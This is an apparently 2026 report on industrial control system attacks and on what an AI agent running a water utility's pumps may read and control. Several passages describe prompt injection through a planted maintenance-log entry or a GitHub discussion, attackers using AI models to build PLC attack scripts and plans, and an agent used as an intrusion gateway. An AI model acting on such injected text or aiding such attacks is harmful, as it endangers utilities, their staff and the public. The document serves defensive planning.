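The Triton malware, found at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, targeted the safety instrumented system, which is meant to shut the plant down before an explosion or leak. A US indictment unsealed in 2022 charges an employee of a Russian defence ministry institute and describes two emergency shutdowns. The controllers had a physical key that could have blocked reprogramming, but staff had left it in the position that allowed it. A mismatch between the controllers' redundant processors triggered a safe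 shutdown. With better code, the attackers might have left the plant running without protection.

These attacks took a long time to prepare. The group behind the 2015 blackout in Ukraine had been inside the power companies' networks for at least six months. At a large Polish heat and power plant, which supplies nearly half a million customers, CERT Polska found signs of intruders dating from March 2025, nine months before they tried to erase the plant's computers. The intruders were particularly interested in the industrial control systems. Security software blocked the erasure, and the plant kept running.

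The attack on the smaller Polish plant fits neither group well. The intruders got in with a factory password but then spent about a week studying the network. The shutdown came eleven days after their first scans. They attacked the controllers that ran the turbine but failed to connect to some motor drives, probably because their reconnaissance was incomplete. Modest preparation was enough to stop the process briefly, but there is no sign that they knew how to damage it.

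Attackers' lack of process knowledge has probably protected many plants with bad passwords, and an AI agent could weaken that protection. To schedule pumping well, the tank's agent needs information about how fast the tank fills, when demand peaks and which settings control the pump. Anyone who can influence the agent can use that information. An attacker might only need to write a plausible reason for keeping the tank unusually full. The agent could then work out the settings, so the attacker wouldn't have to learn how the PLC stores its high mark.

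No publicly known incident has followed this path so far. The attacker must still know enough to ask for something harmful, and can't make the agent do anything its tools don't allow. But this path would spare the attacker much of the work that Stuxnet required, which is a reason to judge an agent by the information it has as well as the actions it can take.

### What limited the harm

People working by hand limited the damage more often than any security product did. Ukrainian crews drove to substations and closed the breakers themselves. Aliquippa's staff ran their station manually. At the smaller Polish plant, operators reset the locked controllers and reloaded saved copies of their programs, starting at about 7:30 in the morning. CERT Polska later found that the attacker had stayed in the network until after 10, but customers never lost heat.

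Manual recovery can destroy evidence, and it works only if someone notices the problem in time. Resetting the Polish controllers erased their logs, which is one reason the investigation took more than three months. If the example tank contains 420 m³ and an attacker keeps the pump running, the volume rises by 80 m³ an hour and staff have two and a quarter hours before the tank overflows. At 580 m³ they have fifteen minutes, which may be less than the drive to the site.

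Physical margins also helped. The Norwegian riverbed had room for forty times the extra water, and Poland's grid had enough other capacity to do without 30 wind and solar sites. These margins, which nobody built as a defence against hackers, work just as well against an AI agent's mistakes.

Luck helped limit the damage from these attacks. Triton failed because its code was faulty. The security company Dragos later argued that the intruders in the 2016 Ukrainian attack also tried to disable protective relays, the devices that disconnect equipment before a fault damages it, but that an error kept this part from working. Otherwise, crews restoring power by hand would have switched unprotected equipment back on. If Dragos is right, the attackers expected this manual recovery and planned for it to cause the damage.

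For an agent, it matters whether an attacker who reaches the controls can reach the limits by the same path. When an intruder reprograms the PLC, an alarm inside it can disappear, but a float switch wired directly to the pump's power supply would still work unless it failed separately.

### Mistaken causes and missing cases

Staff often mistook attacks for ordinary faults. Computerwoche reports that Maroochy's operations coordinator and his colleagues first suspected a neighbouring control system or badly written software, and realised only late one night that a hacker could control some 140 pumping stations. Engineers at the Saudi plant treated the first shutdown as an equipment problem. At the smaller Polish plant, contractors were doing maintenance that morning, and the company assumed they had made a mistake and reported the event only for information. CERT Polska investigated because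 it knew about the other attacks that day.

The opposite error is also possible. On 5 February 2021, an operator at the water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw a cursor move on his screen and raise the setting for sodium hydroxide from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. Small amounts of the chemical control the water's acidity, but large amounts can cause burns. He changed the setting back at once. Three days later, the county sheriff announced that an intruder had used remote-access software to get into the system, and Oldsmar became a standard example of an attack on drinking water.

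In 2023 Oldsmar's former city manager called the incident a non-event and said an employee had probably caused it. The FBI said it had not been able to confirm that a targeted intrusion started it. Oldsmar therefore can't be treated as evidence of what hackers do to water plants. But whether an employee or an intruder entered it, the control screen accepted a value 111 times the usual one, and a person had to catch it.

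An agent will make this kind of diagnosis harder. If the tank overfills, the cause could be a false log entry, a faulty sensor, a new version of the model or a simple mistake such as a lost minus sign. In each case, the PLC's records would show a valid command from the agent. Investigators would need to know what the agent had read before it acted, and few industrial logs record that.

The public record is also skewed. Companies rarely announce attacks that failed, so it contains few examples of defences that worked. They may also keep quiet about successful attacks that customers didn't notice. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) made the incident at the smaller Polish plant public more than seven months after it happened. The cases are good evidence of how attackers get in and what stops them afterwards, but not of what share of attacks a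 strong password prevents, because nobody has counted the attempts.

Investigators can disagree about who carried out even a well-documented attack. CERT Polska attributes the December attacks to a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos pointed, with moderate confidence, to a different group, according to The Hacker News (2026). The answer matters to diplomats, but a wind farm's owner needs to change the same passwords whichever group was responsible.

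### The 2026 attacks

Attackers targeting US infrastructure became more ambitious in 2026. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a warning issued with six other agencies, describes a campaign that has disrupted controllers since at least March. The attackers copied control programs from internet-facing controllers, altered the programs and loaded them back. They also falsified the values on operators' displays. Some changes disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without warning. At one site the altered program kept the normal functions but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits.

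That goes well beyond putting slogans on a screen. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises a study by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The study traces the change to the group that attacked the Unitronics controllers, which spent 18 months preparing to work with equipment from several manufacturers. It didn't need a secret flaw to get in, because the controllers were reachable from the internet. The old division between crude attacks on weak passwords and patient attacks by experts is breaking down, because patient attackers now get in through easy targets such as exposed equipment.

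False displays would affect an AI agent too. The tank's agent can check the reported level against the pump's running hours, but if both numbers pass through the same PLC, an attacker who can reprogram it can make them agree.

In late July 2026 a wave of attacks hit American water utilities. OPB's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) describes attacks on small communities in Minnesota, one of which briefly declared a state of emergency, and on a county outside Atlanta that advised residents to boil their water. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), issued on 30 July with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), reports incidents in at least seven states. The attackers changed the controllers' network addresses and passwords, so utilities could no longer monitor or control the connected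 equipment. Some utilities lost water pressure, and some had flooding.

By early August, at least 12 states had reported attacks, according to CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*, whose sources said officials suspected Iranian-backed hackers. CISA later said it had seen malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed water systems in July alone, as SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports. That figure counts targeted systems, so the number disrupted is probably lower. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States* reports that officials had found no evidence of unsafe drinking water.

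According to the FBI, the harm to each utility depended on the controller's model and function, whether it ran equipment or only monitored it, and whether staff could take over by hand. The difference between monitoring and controlling also matters when deciding an agent's permissions. An attacker who controls an agent that only reads a tank's level can mislead people, but those people still have to act on the false information.

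Small budgets explain some of the exposure. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), an opinion piece by Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky, says that some 45,000 American water systems serve 3,300 people or fewer. Many lack the money and staff for security, and the EPA withdrew an attempt to impose requirements after legal challenges. But *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026), from the water industry's information-sharing centre, WaterISAC, says that the attackers also targeted organisations with mature security programmes.

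The FBI noticed that contractors had given several victims similar network setups, so an attack that worked at one site could work at others. Utilities that buy an agent will probably rely on contractors too. If a contractor installs the same agent with the same permissions at 30 utilities, any mistake in that setup will be repeated at all 30, even if the model is sound.

The FBI suggested several ways to protect equipment that communicates by cellular modem, including a private cellular network, which keeps devices off the public internet. Nine days later CERT Polska reported that the attackers had used such a network to get from a wind farm to the smaller heat and power plant. The network's configuration let any device on it connect to any other. CERT Polska recommends blocking those connections and trusting a private network that someone else runs no more than the internet. A private network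 is still better than connecting equipment directly to the internet, but the utility has to check who else is on it.

### Attackers' use of AI

On 19 August 2026 US agencies warned that attackers were using AI against a common family of Siemens controllers. According to the NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), the attackers generate scripts with AI and disguise them as ordinary monitoring software. They look for internet-exposed controllers that are out of date or badly protected. In some cases they have read and written data in the controllers' memory.

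The agencies judge that the attackers are mainly studying targets and developing their abilities so that they can cause disruption later. The advisory lists possible consequences, such as damaged equipment and injuries to staff, but doesn't report that any have happened. Greig (2026) notes in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* that the advisory also doesn't name a culprit.

It recommends that owners list their controllers, install updates, take the devices off the internet, strengthen passwords and access rules, and watch for unusual activity, all of which would have been familiar advice in 2023. That makes sense if AI has changed how fast attackers work more than what they exploit. Specialists told Sabin (2026), in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, that AI reduces the time and expertise needed to exploit weaknesses that already exist. The physical effects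 had remained limited, though Sabin cites a report in The Telegraph that Iranian-backed hackers caused a four-day shutdown at a British power plant. The type of plant and the devices involved are not public.

Easier access to expertise matters because a lack of it has limited many past attacks. The security company Frenos tested how well ten AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others that the researchers considered frontier models succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%. The best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36.2% of attempts, and the best American one in 5.2%.

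These figures measure only plans, since no equipment moved in the tests. Frenos gave the models information about their targets and asked them to assemble the steps, so the tests skipped the reconnaissance that took a week at the smaller Polish plant. Because Frenos didn't name the models, outsiders can't tell whether the weaker ones lacked the ability or declined to help. The company also sells security testing to industrial firms and benefits from alarm about the subject. However, its setup was fairly simple, and better software around the models might have raised the scores. The laboratory tests by Zhou and colleagues counted lasting physical effects, which are closer to what a plant owner needs to know.

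Attackers can also get better results by paying for more computing power. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated networks, one corporate and one industrial. Performance rose as the researchers let the models use more computing power, with no sign of levelling off. A gap between models may therefore matter less to a well-funded attacker than it appears to in Frenos's percentages.

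The best-documented real attempt failed. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes an intrusion at the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, which Dragos examined. The attacker was looking for data to steal and used Anthropic's Claude to write about 17,000 lines of software for the job. Claude identified the utility's industrial gateway as a valuable target, and the attacker then told it to attack. Claude tried common passwords, but the utility had chosen decent ones, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker ever saw anything behind the gateway.

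Good passwords were enough that time. But the attacker was not after the industrial equipment at first and learned of its importance from the model. An AI agent that connects a utility's office network to its PLCs is a similar gateway, and an intruder's model would probably recognise it as one. Unlike Monterrey's gateway, the agent also reads text and may act on it.

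## Deciding what an agent may read and control

A utility that wants an agent to help run its pumps should decide what the agent may read and change before a contractor builds the tools and staff come to rely on them. It can first ask whether fixed automation would do the job, because then it would have no agent to defend. If not, it can list every reading, text source and command the agent would reach, note the worst physical result of each command, and choose how much freedom the agent gets with each.

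### Whether fixed automation would do

The example town uses 960 m³ of water a day and the pump supplies 120 m³/h, so the pump has to run for eight hours in every 24, and a scheduler can only choose which hours. A timer that runs the pump for four hours twice a day, with eight hours between runs, would keep the stored volume between 100 and 420 m³. If electricity prices change through the day, a conventional optimisation program can find the cheapest hours. Neither the timer nor the program needs a language model, and an attacker can't manipulate either with a planted sentence.

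A timer can't react to the maintenance log as the agent can. But with only one tank, a technician who reads a note about a faulty sensor can adjust the timer. An agent is easier to justify at a utility with 50 tanks and hundreds of log entries a week.

CISA and the eight other agencies behind the December 2025 guidance recommend this kind of comparison. They advise owners to consider whether an established technology meets the need before trying a more complex AI system, and whether they have the capacity to maintain one. In their example, a fictional company wants 30 days' warning of generator failures and sets targets in advance, including 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and few false alarms. The NSA (2025), one of the nine agencies, advises owners to integrate AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks.

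For the tank, a sensible target would be a lower electricity bill than with the timer. Comparing the agent with unscheduled pumping would credit it with savings that a cheap timer could make.

### Listing what the agent can reach

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts agents' tools into three classes that suit such a list. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent. For physical equipment, it helps to divide what the agent reads further, into measurements and text, and to record who can write to each text source. For example, the agent reads both the tank's level and its maintenance log, but a contractor can write text only in the log.

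Stein also separates narrow tools, such as one that reads a single tank's level, from general ones, such as one that runs any code or operates a web browser. An agent with a general tool can write new commands, so nobody can list in advance every command it might use. From November 2024 to February 2026, action tools grew from 27% to 65% of the use Stein measured, mainly because of general tools. Stein counted downloads of public tools, 90% of them for software work, so the figures are weak evidence about industrial plants. But a contractor who assembles an agent from ready-made parts may include a general tool that the utility never asked for.

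An agent with only a few tools may still be able to issue many different commands. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes agents at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research centre in Illinois. One set of tools there includes a single tool that can set values on many different devices. The inventory therefore has to name the devices and settings within the agent's reach, since they can't be identified from the tool names.

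The next step is to write down the worst physical result of each command and whether staff could undo that result, which is often hard even when the command is easy to reverse. For example, if a pump floods basements, a second command can stop the pump but can't remove the water.

General statistics about reversible actions are a poor guide for physical equipment. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls appeared irreversible. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, and Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified each call separately. A call to start a pump would probably look reversible to a classifier that didn't know how full the tank was. Someone who knows the process should judge whether an action is reversible, and should assume the tank is nearly full or nearly empty.

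### Four levels of control

An agent with read-only access can check the tank's level and the log and answer questions about them. An agent at the advising level also drafts a pumping schedule, which an operator enters by hand. An agent that acts after approval enters the schedule itself once an operator agrees, and one that acts alone enters it without waiting for approval.

Nuclear regulators have used a similar scale. Nextgov's *Regulatory Agency Issues First Document Addressing AI in Nuclear Operations* (2022) describes a US draft with levels from 1, where people make the decisions, to 4, where fully autonomous machines do. GlobalSpec's *Guidelines cover AI use in the nuclear sector* reports that a later document from nuclear regulators also considers the consequences of a failure. Those consequences differ between commands, which is a good reason to choose a level for each command instead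 of one for the whole agent. An agent might send a daily report on its own but need approval to run a pump.

An agent that only advises is much more secure than one that acts after approval, even though a person decides in both cases. The advising agent has no permission to change anything, so an attacker who manipulates it still has to get a bad schedule past the operator who types it in. An agent that acts after approval has that permission, and the utility depends on software to make it wait.

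The program that runs an agent may not require anyone to approve the agent's commands. In the tools Du and colleagues describe, a command to set a device or start a measurement takes effect immediately. The designers deliberately left approval to the program that runs the agent, because the operator uses that program. They warn that if it has no approval step, the agent will move equipment without review. A buyer should therefore ask which program enforces approval and who can turn approval off.

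Approval is also less useful if people stop reading what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

### The December 2025 guidance

The nine agencies' guidance gives examples of AI at each Purdue level. At level 1, some modern PLCs run small predictive models that detect anomalies or balance loads. Models at level 2 check for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators, and models at level 3 predict maintenance needs or make recommendations. Language models and agents are used at levels 4 and 5, for example to improve business processes.

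These are examples of typical uses, and the agencies don't forbid others. But a utility can't cite them to support letting a language model change a pump's schedule at level 1.

The agencies' strongest warning is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because they can produce plausible but false information. By safety the agencies mean physical safety, so the warning doesn't cover every choice an agent might make. Whether the pump starts at two or four in the morning affects only cost when the tank is half full, but the same choice can cause a flood when the tank is nearly full.

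A utility can keep the agent out of safety decisions only if something else handles them, such as the float switch that cuts the pump's power. If the utility removed the switch because the agent already monitors the level, it would unintentionally leave a safety decision to a language model.

The agencies also advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person involved, because of safety and delays. Problems can escalate before operators notice them. This advice allows some independent action, but the agencies want owners to set thresholds at which a process returns to conventional automation or manual control. They also worry that operators who rely on AI will lose the skills to run equipment by hand, as crews did to limit the damage in Ukraine and Aliquippa.

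For AI that a supplier has built into a product, the agencies recommend contracts that require the supplier to describe the AI features and disclose signs that the AI can act inappropriately. Contracts should also specify when the features can be turned on or off, and give the operator control over this. Otherwise, a utility might get an agent through a routine software update without ever deciding to connect one. For the operator's control to be of much use, turning off the AI must not also turn off the pump screens.

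Language models have improved a great deal since the guidance came out a year ago, which weakens its argument about false information. The improvement does less to address the agencies' other concerns, including that an AI system's decisions are hard to trace and that it may not meet industrial safety standards. The Australian-led guidance of May 2026 was no more permissive, since it recommended agents only for low-risk tasks.

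### What AI controls now

Companies and journalists use "AI agent" for very different systems, some of which contain no language model.

| Where | Kind of AI | What it controls or produces | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Light Source, California | Language-model agent | Accelerator settings, after an operator approves | In use |
| Advanced Photon Source, Illinois | Language-model agents | Instrument settings and measurement runs | In use at some instruments |
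| Fadhili gas plant, Saudi Arabia | Reinforcement learning | A gas-treatment unit, directly | In use, with early results |
| US power companies | Forecasting and optimisation | Demand forecasts, maintenance priorities, plans for running power plants | In use |
| Texas grid | Machine learning | Planning of new grid connections | Joint project with MIT |
| US grid operations | Tools to support operators | Nothing yet | Funding announced in July 2026 |
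| Factories | Language-model agents | A simulated conveyor; a real PLC and spray-coating machine | Research |
| Homes | Language-model assistants | Lights, thermostats and locks that the owner has linked | On sale |

The California agent is a well-documented case of a language model controlling large working equipment. Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments*, connected the agent to an accelerator whose control system has more than 230,000 variables. A physicist asked it to move a set of magnets through their range while measuring the beam. The agent found the right variables, wrote the script and ran the experiment. An interruption to the beam wastes at least half an hour and disrupts dozens of other experiments, so the laboratory requires an operator to approve every change the agent makes to the control system.

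Preparation took a few minutes instead of several hours, which Hellert and colleagues describe as a hundredfold improvement. The experiment still took about an hour. If preparation would otherwise have taken four hours, the whole job went from five hours to a little over one. That is a large saving, but it comes from one demonstration.

The Illinois centre uses more than one level of control. Besides the tools that act immediately, its staff are developing an assistant that can only look things up and draft commands for a person to review. Du and colleagues want agents to take over routine setup and calibration so that scientists can concentrate on the science, which they argue is a greater benefit than more measurements per hour.

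The gas plant has gone furthest in letting AI act alone. Yokogawa (2025) reports that several AI agents directly control the removal of acidic gases there. They use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions score best. Yokogawa trained them in a simulator, introduced them in three phases and kept the plant's existing safety functions. Yokogawa, which supplied the system, reported before finishing its evaluation that the plant used 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the gases), used about 5% less electricity, and needed fewer manual interventions.

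Yokogawa's agents aren't AI agents as defined here, because no language model chooses their actions. They can make mistakes, and a false sensor reading could mislead them, but they don't read maintenance logs.

Power companies also report savings of $20 million from choosing better which power plants to run, and up to $100,000 an hour from forecasting, according to *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments* (Larson, 2026). The hourly figure describes the best hours, so it shouldn't be multiplied by the hours in a year. The other uses reported in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) are forecasting demand and deciding which maintenance to do first. A bad forecast can be expensive, but people or conventional software still have to act on it.

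Two other grid projects are further from controlling equipment. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) describes work by MIT and the Texas grid operator ERCOT on planning new connections. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) describes federal funding for tools that would help manage grid operations and support operators in real time.

Homes are ahead of factories in that ordinary customers can already buy agents for them. Amazon's Alexa+, for example, can change the lights, thermostats and locks its owner has linked. Unlocking the front door by mistake can do more harm than switching the wrong lamp, so a household has the same reason as a utility to set a level for each command. In commercial buildings, software that adjusts heating and cooling is usually closer to Yokogawa's system than to a language-model agent.

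Agents that control laboratory robots could do even more harm. Du and colleagues mention an earlier demonstration in which agents operated a robotic platform for making materials. Anthropic found a group of tool calls about moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals, but couldn't tell whether any real containers moved.

Most of the energy and material savings at working sites come from systems that process numbers. Language-model agents have so far mainly saved skilled people's time. WaterAdmin's simulated energy savings are a partial exception, but they came with low water pressure. A utility that mainly wants cheaper pumping should therefore look first at a conventional optimiser, and consider a language model if its staff can't keep up with the logs.

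### The list for the tank

Suppose the utility has enough tanks and log entries to want an agent anyway. Its list for the example tank could look like this.

| Item | Who or what can change it | Worst physical result | Can staff undo it? | Agent's access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level reading | The sensor, or anyone who can alter it or the PLC | A false value leads to an overflow or an empty tank | Only if they notice in time | Read |
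| Maintenance log | Technicians and contractors | A false entry leads to an overflow or an empty tank | Only if they notice in time | Read |
| Pumping schedule | Operators and the agent | Overflow after 2¼ hours, or an empty tank after 10½ | They can refill the tank but can't reverse a flood | Change after approval |
| Low and high marks | Engineers | The PLC no longer stops the pump before an overflow | They can restore the marks but can't reverse a flood | Read |
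| PLC program and passwords | Engineers | Staff lose control of the pump | Yes, by hand and from backups | None |

The times assume that the tank starts at 420 m³ and that the PLC's marks don't work. The list should show what a command could do if no other safeguard stopped it.

The agent could also control pumping by moving the low and high marks, but the list doesn't allow it. The marks are meant to stop the pump if the schedule is wrong. An agent that could change both the schedule and the marks could make a mistake and remove the protection against it at the same time.

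For this tank alone, advising would probably be enough, because an operator can type in two start times in a minute. Approval starts to save significant work when the agent prepares schedules for 50 tanks. Operators also have far fewer requests to read if they approve one schedule per tank per day instead of every pump start.

What the agent reads under either of the two reading rows can influence a schedule that an operator then approves, even though neither row lets the agent control the pump. If contractors can add entries by email, the list should name everyone who can send one.

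### How an agent's reach grows after approval

Six months later, the approved list may no longer match what the agent can read and control. An operator who has accepted a hundred good schedules may ask to let the agent move a run by up to half an hour without approval. That seems reasonable, since it changes the volume by at most 60 m³. Extending the limit to two hours would raise the maximum change to 240 m³, more than the 180 m³ of space left in the example tank.

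In Anthropic's data on its coding agent, Claude Code, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

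That may work well for programmers, who can usually restore an earlier version of a file. It is riskier for equipment, because an operator has to notice a problem and act before it causes physical damage, and an operator responsible for 50 tanks can't watch them all.

An agent's reach can grow without anyone changing the agent. If an engineer gives the agent's account access to a new valve, a general tool for setting devices may work on that valve the same day. If the utility lets a new contractor write in the log, another company can influence the schedule. A supplier can add an AI feature in an update. An advising agent can gain influence without new permissions if operators start copying its drafts unchecked. New York's audit of utilities' use of AI cited risk in "growing dependency", according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

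To catch this, the utility needs a dated copy of the approved list, a current record of the agent's permissions and a log of the agent's actions. It needs the permissions record because a permission the agent has never used won't appear in the log, and it needs the log because the permissions don't show whether operators still check the schedules. Du and colleagues recommend logging who made each call, the tool used, the values sent, the result and any operator override. They also recommend that staff review and number each new version of the tools and instructions, so that no change goes unnoticed.

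For the tank, the log should also record the text the agent read before drafting each schedule and how long the operator took to approve it. A monthly comparison could then reveal a new setting, a new author in the maintenance log or approvals that take two seconds. But one expert told Wilden that most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why.

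## Proving identity and limiting permissions

A list of what an agent may read and control has no effect until a program enforces it. For each request, that program has to verify the identity of the person or program making it (authentication), then check whether they are allowed to make it (authorization). These checks would have stopped several of the device attacks, and they work for agents too. But they can't detect whether someone has misled an agent with a valid identity and the right permissions.

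### What authentication repairs

Many industrial controllers can't check who is sending them commands. A controller that uses ordinary Modbus, a widely used industrial protocol, will act on a valid command from any machine that can reach it. Modbus had no secured version until 2018. Few plants have adopted it, according to *Secure Data Bridging in Industry 4.0* (2026), which is understandable given how long control equipment stays in service.

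Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) counts roughly 134,000 industrial control hosts that anyone can reach from the internet. About 70% of them are on consumer and mobile networks, where registration data often lists the telecommunications company instead of the operator, so a researcher who finds an exposed pump controller there may not know whom to warn.

Authentication keeps strangers out of networked equipment. A strong password would probably have protected the Norwegian dam's control panel, and decent passwords did protect the industrial gateway in Monterrey. If a programmable logic controller (PLC) can't check identities itself, its owner can put it behind a gateway that does, as long as there is no other route to the PLC.

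An agent adds a second place to protect, because its tools often run in a separate program, a tool server, which holds the credentials for the PLC. A stranger who can connect to that server can run the pump tool directly, without planting any text or manipulating the model.

### Agent servers open to strangers

Most public measurements cover servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024 for connecting models to tools. An MCP server sends each client a list of its tools with plain-language descriptions, and runs the tools on request. Developers often write these servers to run on their own computers, where a login seems unnecessary, and later put them on a network.

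In December 2025 the security company Bitsight reported finding roughly 1,000 MCP servers on the public internet with no authorization. In *It's 2 AM*, Bitsight's account of the search, Cruz blames the protocol for making authorization optional, which lets developers easily skip it when they move from a demonstration to real use.

Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* later reported larger counts, with 12,520 services reachable without authentication on 28 April 2026 and a dataset of more than 21,000 servers by 6 May. Much of that increase probably came from better searching, since Censys had started collecting the data only on 24 April. Bitsight had also checked a narrower list of likely addresses, so the rise from 1,000 to 21,000 is a poor measure of how fast the problem is growing.

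Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, contacted 7,973 live servers. About 41% had no authentication and 29% used a fixed key. The remaining 30% used OAuth, a standard that gives a program limited permission to act for a user without learning the user's password. Most of the open servers the group sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one that a company had meant for internal use gave anyone access to more than 5,000 customer records.

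Requiring a login didn't make a server safe. All 119 OAuth servers that the group could fully test had at least one flaw, usually in how they registered new client programs. Flaws may be less common among 316 others, which the group couldn't test because of strict corporate access controls.

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, found in July that 91.8% of 414 servers lacked OAuth. That figure counts servers that require a fixed key as well as those with no authentication, so the comparable figure from the larger study is about 70%, rather than the 41% with no authentication. Padilla also found that 41.6% of the servers in one scan had disappeared three days later. Padilla takes this as a sign of rapid deployment without security review, but it also suggests that many of the servers were brief experiments.

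Few of the exposed servers seem able to control physical equipment. Censys classed 74 of its 12,520 services as controlling IoT or smart-home devices, judging by the tools' names without running them. On this evidence, open agent servers are a tiny problem for physical equipment compared with the 134,000 exposed control hosts. But internet scans miss servers on internal networks, where a utility would normally put the tank's server. Another 687 services offered control of the computer they ran on, which may share a network with a PLC. SANS reports that scanners are already searching the internet for open MCP servers, so strangers would probably find a server exposed by accident.

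### What current MCP authorization provides

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the version dated 28 July, sets out the current rules. They are still optional and apply to servers that clients reach over HTTP. A server that runs as a local program should instead take its credentials from its environment.

When a client first contacts a protected tool server, the server rejects the request and points the client to an authorization server. The user logs in there and approves a set of permissions, called scopes. The authorization server then issues an access token, which the client must send with every request. The tool server has to check that the token is meant for that server, so a token stolen from the utility's calendar service wouldn't work on the pump tool.

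Clients should request only the scopes they need. If a later request needs more, the tool server refuses it and names the missing scope, and the client can ask the user to approve it. This is convenient in an office, but at a water utility, a false log entry could lead an agent to trigger a request for wider access, and a busy operator might approve it. The utility could define one scope for reading the tank's level and another for controlling the pumping, and have the authorization server refuse the agent any others.

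The rules also forbid a tool server to pass a client's token to another system. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that this can bypass security checks and make the other system's logs show the wrong identity. The tank's tool server should therefore have its own credentials for the PLC, and these should never appear in the model's input. In the PLC experiment described earlier, the model's instructions contained the machine's credentials, which an attacker might get the model to output.

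Tabata (2026) argues in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that the July changes apply identity practices companies already use and require no new model of access management. This helps a utility whose staff know those practices. But a valid token shows only that the request came from the tank's agent, not why the agent made it.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the same gap in a story that Hardy calls nearly true. It took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers there used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. They could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on its own use, so Tymshare had given it permission to write files in the directory where it was stored.

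Tymshare's billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the billing file's name and told the compiler to write its debugging output there. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write to that file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Better authentication would not have prevented the damage in Hardy's compiler example, because the operating system had correctly identified the program making the request, and that program had permission. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the customer's and its own, with no way to specify which one to use for a particular file.

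Hardy objects to having the compiler reject the billing file's name because the directory contained other sensitive files, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to choose between its two authorities, but some other programs needed more than two.

Hardy prefers capabilities, which both identify a file and grant permission to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A customer with no right to the billing file couldn't give the compiler a capability for it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capability systems and ordinary access control are fundamentally different.

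The tank's agent is in much the same position as the compiler. A contractor is allowed to write in the maintenance log but not to control the pumping, while the agent is allowed to read the log and control the pumping. If the contractor's entry leads the agent to overfill the tank, the contractor has in effect used the agent's permission, and the PLC has received a valid command from an authorised client.

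Separating the two sources of authority is harder for an agent. The compiler received the customer's file name as a separate field, so a better system could have attached the customer's rights to it. The model receives the log entry as text, along with the operator's request and the agent's standing instructions, and combines them all into one decision, so nobody can identify which part of the resulting command came from the contractor.

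Censys describes a May 2025 demonstration in which Invariant Labs placed instructions in a discussion on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An agent with legitimate access to a user's account read the discussion and revealed information about the user's private projects.

### Controls on identity and permissions

The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends that every agent have its own identity and cryptographic keys, and that systems reject any agent missing from a trusted register. If the agents for 50 tanks share one key, a thief who steals it can reach all 50, much as one default password can open every device that uses it. The utility also can't cut off one misbehaving agent without cutting off the others.

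The agencies also want credentials to expire when a job is finished. The tank's agent might need to write to its tool server only once a day, so a credential could last ten minutes. Someone who stole it could use it for at most ten minutes instead of months. But one command sent in that time could keep the pump running all night, because the credential's expiry doesn't cancel commands the PLC has already accepted.

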